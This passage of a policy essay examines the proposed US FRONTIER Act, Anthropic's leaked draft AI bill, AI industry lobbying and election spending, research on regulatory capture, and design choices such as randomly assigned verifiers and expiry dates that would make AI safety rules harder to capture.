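|---|---|---|
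| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly audit; register with the government |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough |

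The yearly audit checks only whether a company keeps its own promises. The verifier judges whether those promises would reduce the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level, meaning one outweighed by the model's expected benefits. Verifiers could see the developer's unredacted records at any time. According to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, verifiers would report to the developer and the government every six months.

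A verifier who found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court.

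These safeguards would have helped Anthropic in June 2026. Under such an order, Lutnick would have had to state his reasons and the conditions for lifting the suspension. But the bill requires this procedure only for orders based on an imminent catastrophic risk, so the Commerce Department might still try to use export controls on other grounds.

The tiers put the heaviest duties on the largest companies, whereas a company trying to shut out start-ups would want the opposite. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, says the bill affects only a "handful of companies". A company at the bottom of the top tier would spend about $3.3 billion a year on development, so paying a verifier $20 million would add 0.6 per cent.

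King found a loophole that favours some newcomers too much. The top tier covers only companies that meet both the revenue test and the spending test, so a research company with nothing on sale yet could spend more than $10 billion without entering it. That company would also escape the middle tier. King would apply the top tier to any company that met either test. He also wants the government to be able to lower the computing threshold, which the bill only lets it raise.

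The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, such as audits and incident reports. One national rule could help small developers most, because complying with many state laws would multiply their fixed costs. But ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI rules, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that states would lose these powers immediately, while a market in verifiers would take years to develop. ARI also points out that the ban on state rules has no expiry date, and that the bill leaves the first decision about releasing a dangerous model to its developer.

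If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been privately circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describe its terms. It resembles the FRONTIER Act in requiring outside evaluation and in its definition of a catastrophe, but differs in several important ways:

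| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Need a government licence | Register and certify themselves |
| Blocking a model | Commerce secretary decides; developer can appeal | Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |
| Setting standards | Commerce Department can set them for evaluators and safety frameworks | Commerce Department cannot set them |
| State action | No new duties on frontier safety | The same, and states may not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

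Safety advocates were angry about all four. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, predicted that evaluators without licences would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complained about the draft's instructions to the court. The court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm from leaving the model available. It would also owe no deference to the government's experts or to the evaluators.

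Hashim thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in other respects. It has good provisions on company security, and it covers models that escape containment and the risks of AI doing AI research. Requiring a court order is also a reasonable protection in itself, given how the government treated Anthropic in June. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs told lawmakers that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

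The draft fits poorly with the claim that Anthropic wants strict rules to exclude its competitors. A company with that aim would want demanding standards and expensive licences, but the draft has neither. It provides for lenient evaluators, a high threshold for government action, and no stricter rules later unless Congress acts, which is much closer to what a company would write to reduce its own burden.

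The writer Zvi Mowshowitz suggests another motive: Anthropic now fears the government's power over it more than it fears a government too weak to regulate the industry. That would explain the reliance on a court. It explains the self-certified evaluators less well, although a hostile administration could also abuse a power to license evaluators.

The draft also counts against the more charitable theory that a safety-minded company will reliably ask for strict rules. Amodei had asked in June for the power to block dangerous models. The draft included that power, but attached so many conditions that, in Calvin's view, blocking a model might become harder than it is under existing law.

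### What the companies lobbied and paid for

Anthropic had taken a similar position on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to prepare safety plans and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments that would limit the state's power to act before any harm occurred and remove a proposed new agency. After the legislature made many of those changes, Amodei told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it.

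Most of the large companies opposed the strictest state bill they had faced. Anthropic eventually gave it qualified support, after helping to weaken it. The next year the company endorsed SB 53, a milder law based mainly on disclosure. This record suggests that most of the industry wanted light rules and that Anthropic would accept somewhat heavier ones.

The 2026 congressional elections produced clearer evidence because American law requires political committees to report what they spend. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Most of the money came from two networks:

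- Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among its largest donors.
- Public First wanted stronger safeguards and had significant backing from Anthropic.

Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a non-profit associated with the network, on condition that the money not be used for elections.

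The networks' largest contest was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who sought the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million for the race, which was 42 per cent of the two networks' spending on primaries.

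In that race, the side that wanted stronger rules spent nearly twice as much as the other. This spending is fair evidence for the suspicion that Anthropic seeks protection, and better evidence than the company's leaked draft. But other industry leaders, including Brockman, the president of Anthropic's main competitor, OpenAI, paid to defeat Bores, who wrote a law that applies only to large developers. If such laws protected OpenAI, Brockman would have had little reason to fund the campaign.

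The money bought little in the general election. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, its biggest bet on a competitive race, but the bet failed. By late October only 5 per cent of the networks' spending had gone to competitive general-election races. Sledge quotes observers who think the industry had realised how unpopular it was. In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

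### Studies of capture in AI policy

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from government, universities and policy groups about the AI industry's influence on regulation. As far as the researchers knew, none of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most feared that the industry's influence would lead to rules that were too weak, or to no rules at all. Agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems politicians discuss, came up in 15 of the interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, and influence over academics in 10.

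Most of these experts did not think that the industry had already captured American AI policy. Their answers are opinions from a small group and predate the disputes of 2026, but they are still useful because experts see meetings and draft texts that the public doesn't.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), listed 27 methods of regulatory capture, including lobbying, private meetings and hiring former officials, and searched for them in 100 news articles about AI regulation. They found 249 instances. Nearly half of the articles also contained an argument that served to justify the companies' conduct. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 per cent of articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15 per cent. The researchers also often found companies ignoring existing laws on matters such as privacy and copyright, or interpreting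 them in disputed ways.

These figures depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Experts had collected 25 of them because they concerned capture, and the other 75 came from Reuters. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group but only 3 per cent of the second. The coding also took a good deal of judgement. Two people read each article, and before discussing their answers they identified exactly the same methods in only 21 of the 100.

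The list may affect the result. It has two entries about companies setting industry standards but none specifically about asking for strict laws to keep competitors out, so readers were less likely to record that tactic. The study also doesn't measure whether companies got the policies they wanted, as its authors acknowledge. The study is good evidence that companies often argue against regulation, but weak evidence that they rarely seek regulation to protect themselves from competitors.

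Some critics of regulation partly agree. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, yet says that large technology companies have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new ones. That concession deserves some weight because the opposite claim would have helped the paper's argument. Dickinson, who would rely mainly on ordinary law and the courts, describes a subtler danger in which officials who lack expertise ask the leading companies for advice, and the companies recommend their own internal practices as the standard for everyone. A competitor that builds AI differently then has trouble complying.

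The FRONTIER Act would run some risk of this, since it would require developers to follow widely accepted industry practices. The remedy is for the government to have its own experts. According to King, the June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, the government's testing body, but the July bill left that funding out.

### Rules that are harder to capture

The airline licences suggest a simple precaution. A law can require a regulator to approve, by a fixed deadline, every applicant that meets the safety standard, and can forbid it to consider whether the market needs another company. Established developers would then have no say in whether a newcomer got its licence.

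Size thresholds protect small companies but impose new duties abruptly on companies that cross them. Lawmakers can make this more gradual by phasing the duties in. A company whose revenue had just passed $500 million might publish a safety plan in the first year and pay for an audit only in the third, or when its revenue reached $1 billion. The threshold should also rise with inflation, or it will gradually cover smaller companies than Congress intended.

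The bigger weakness of both federal proposals is that developers would choose and pay their own evaluators. King expects competition to reward good work, because no developer wants a slow or incompetent evaluator and the government could withdraw a careless one's licence. But developers may also prefer lenient evaluators.

Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem in a large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. They reported in 2013 that these auditors found 7 per cent of factories above the limit for one pollutant, when the true figure was 59 per cent. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit,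 and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

An AI law could copy this by charging developers a levy, which the government would use to assign verifiers the developers hadn't chosen. A levy of 0.1 per cent of revenue would cost Anthropic $68 million a year and a company at the $500 million threshold $500,000. It would also solve most of the fixed-cost problem, because each company would pay in proportion to its revenue. But AI safety is harder to measure than smoke, so rechecking a verifier's work would take more skill. The FRONTIER Act does at least require a yearly report to Congress on whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

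Safety rules need competition rules alongside them. Vipra and Korinek want regulators to hold the leading developers to high safety standards and stop them from using their position to keep competitors out. They cite GPT-4, which OpenAI shared before its release with a few chosen partners, including Stripe, a payments company in which Altman had invested. A law that allowed early access for safety reasons could require developers to choose partners by published criteria. The guidance on safety agreements that CNAS wants would also help, if it allowed companies to agree on testing but not on prices.

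Finally, lawmakers can give rules an expiry date. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it set a date for abolishing the Civil Aeronautics Board, which closed at the end of 1984. The FRONTIER Act would put time limits on emergency orders, but its restrictions on state laws would be permanent.

An expiry date can also help the industry, because companies can lobby at each renewal and win by delaying the vote until the rule lapses. Congress could avoid this by making the safety duties permanent and letting only the limits on state laws expire, say after five years. If a future Congress failed to act, developers would still have their federal duties, and the states could add their own.
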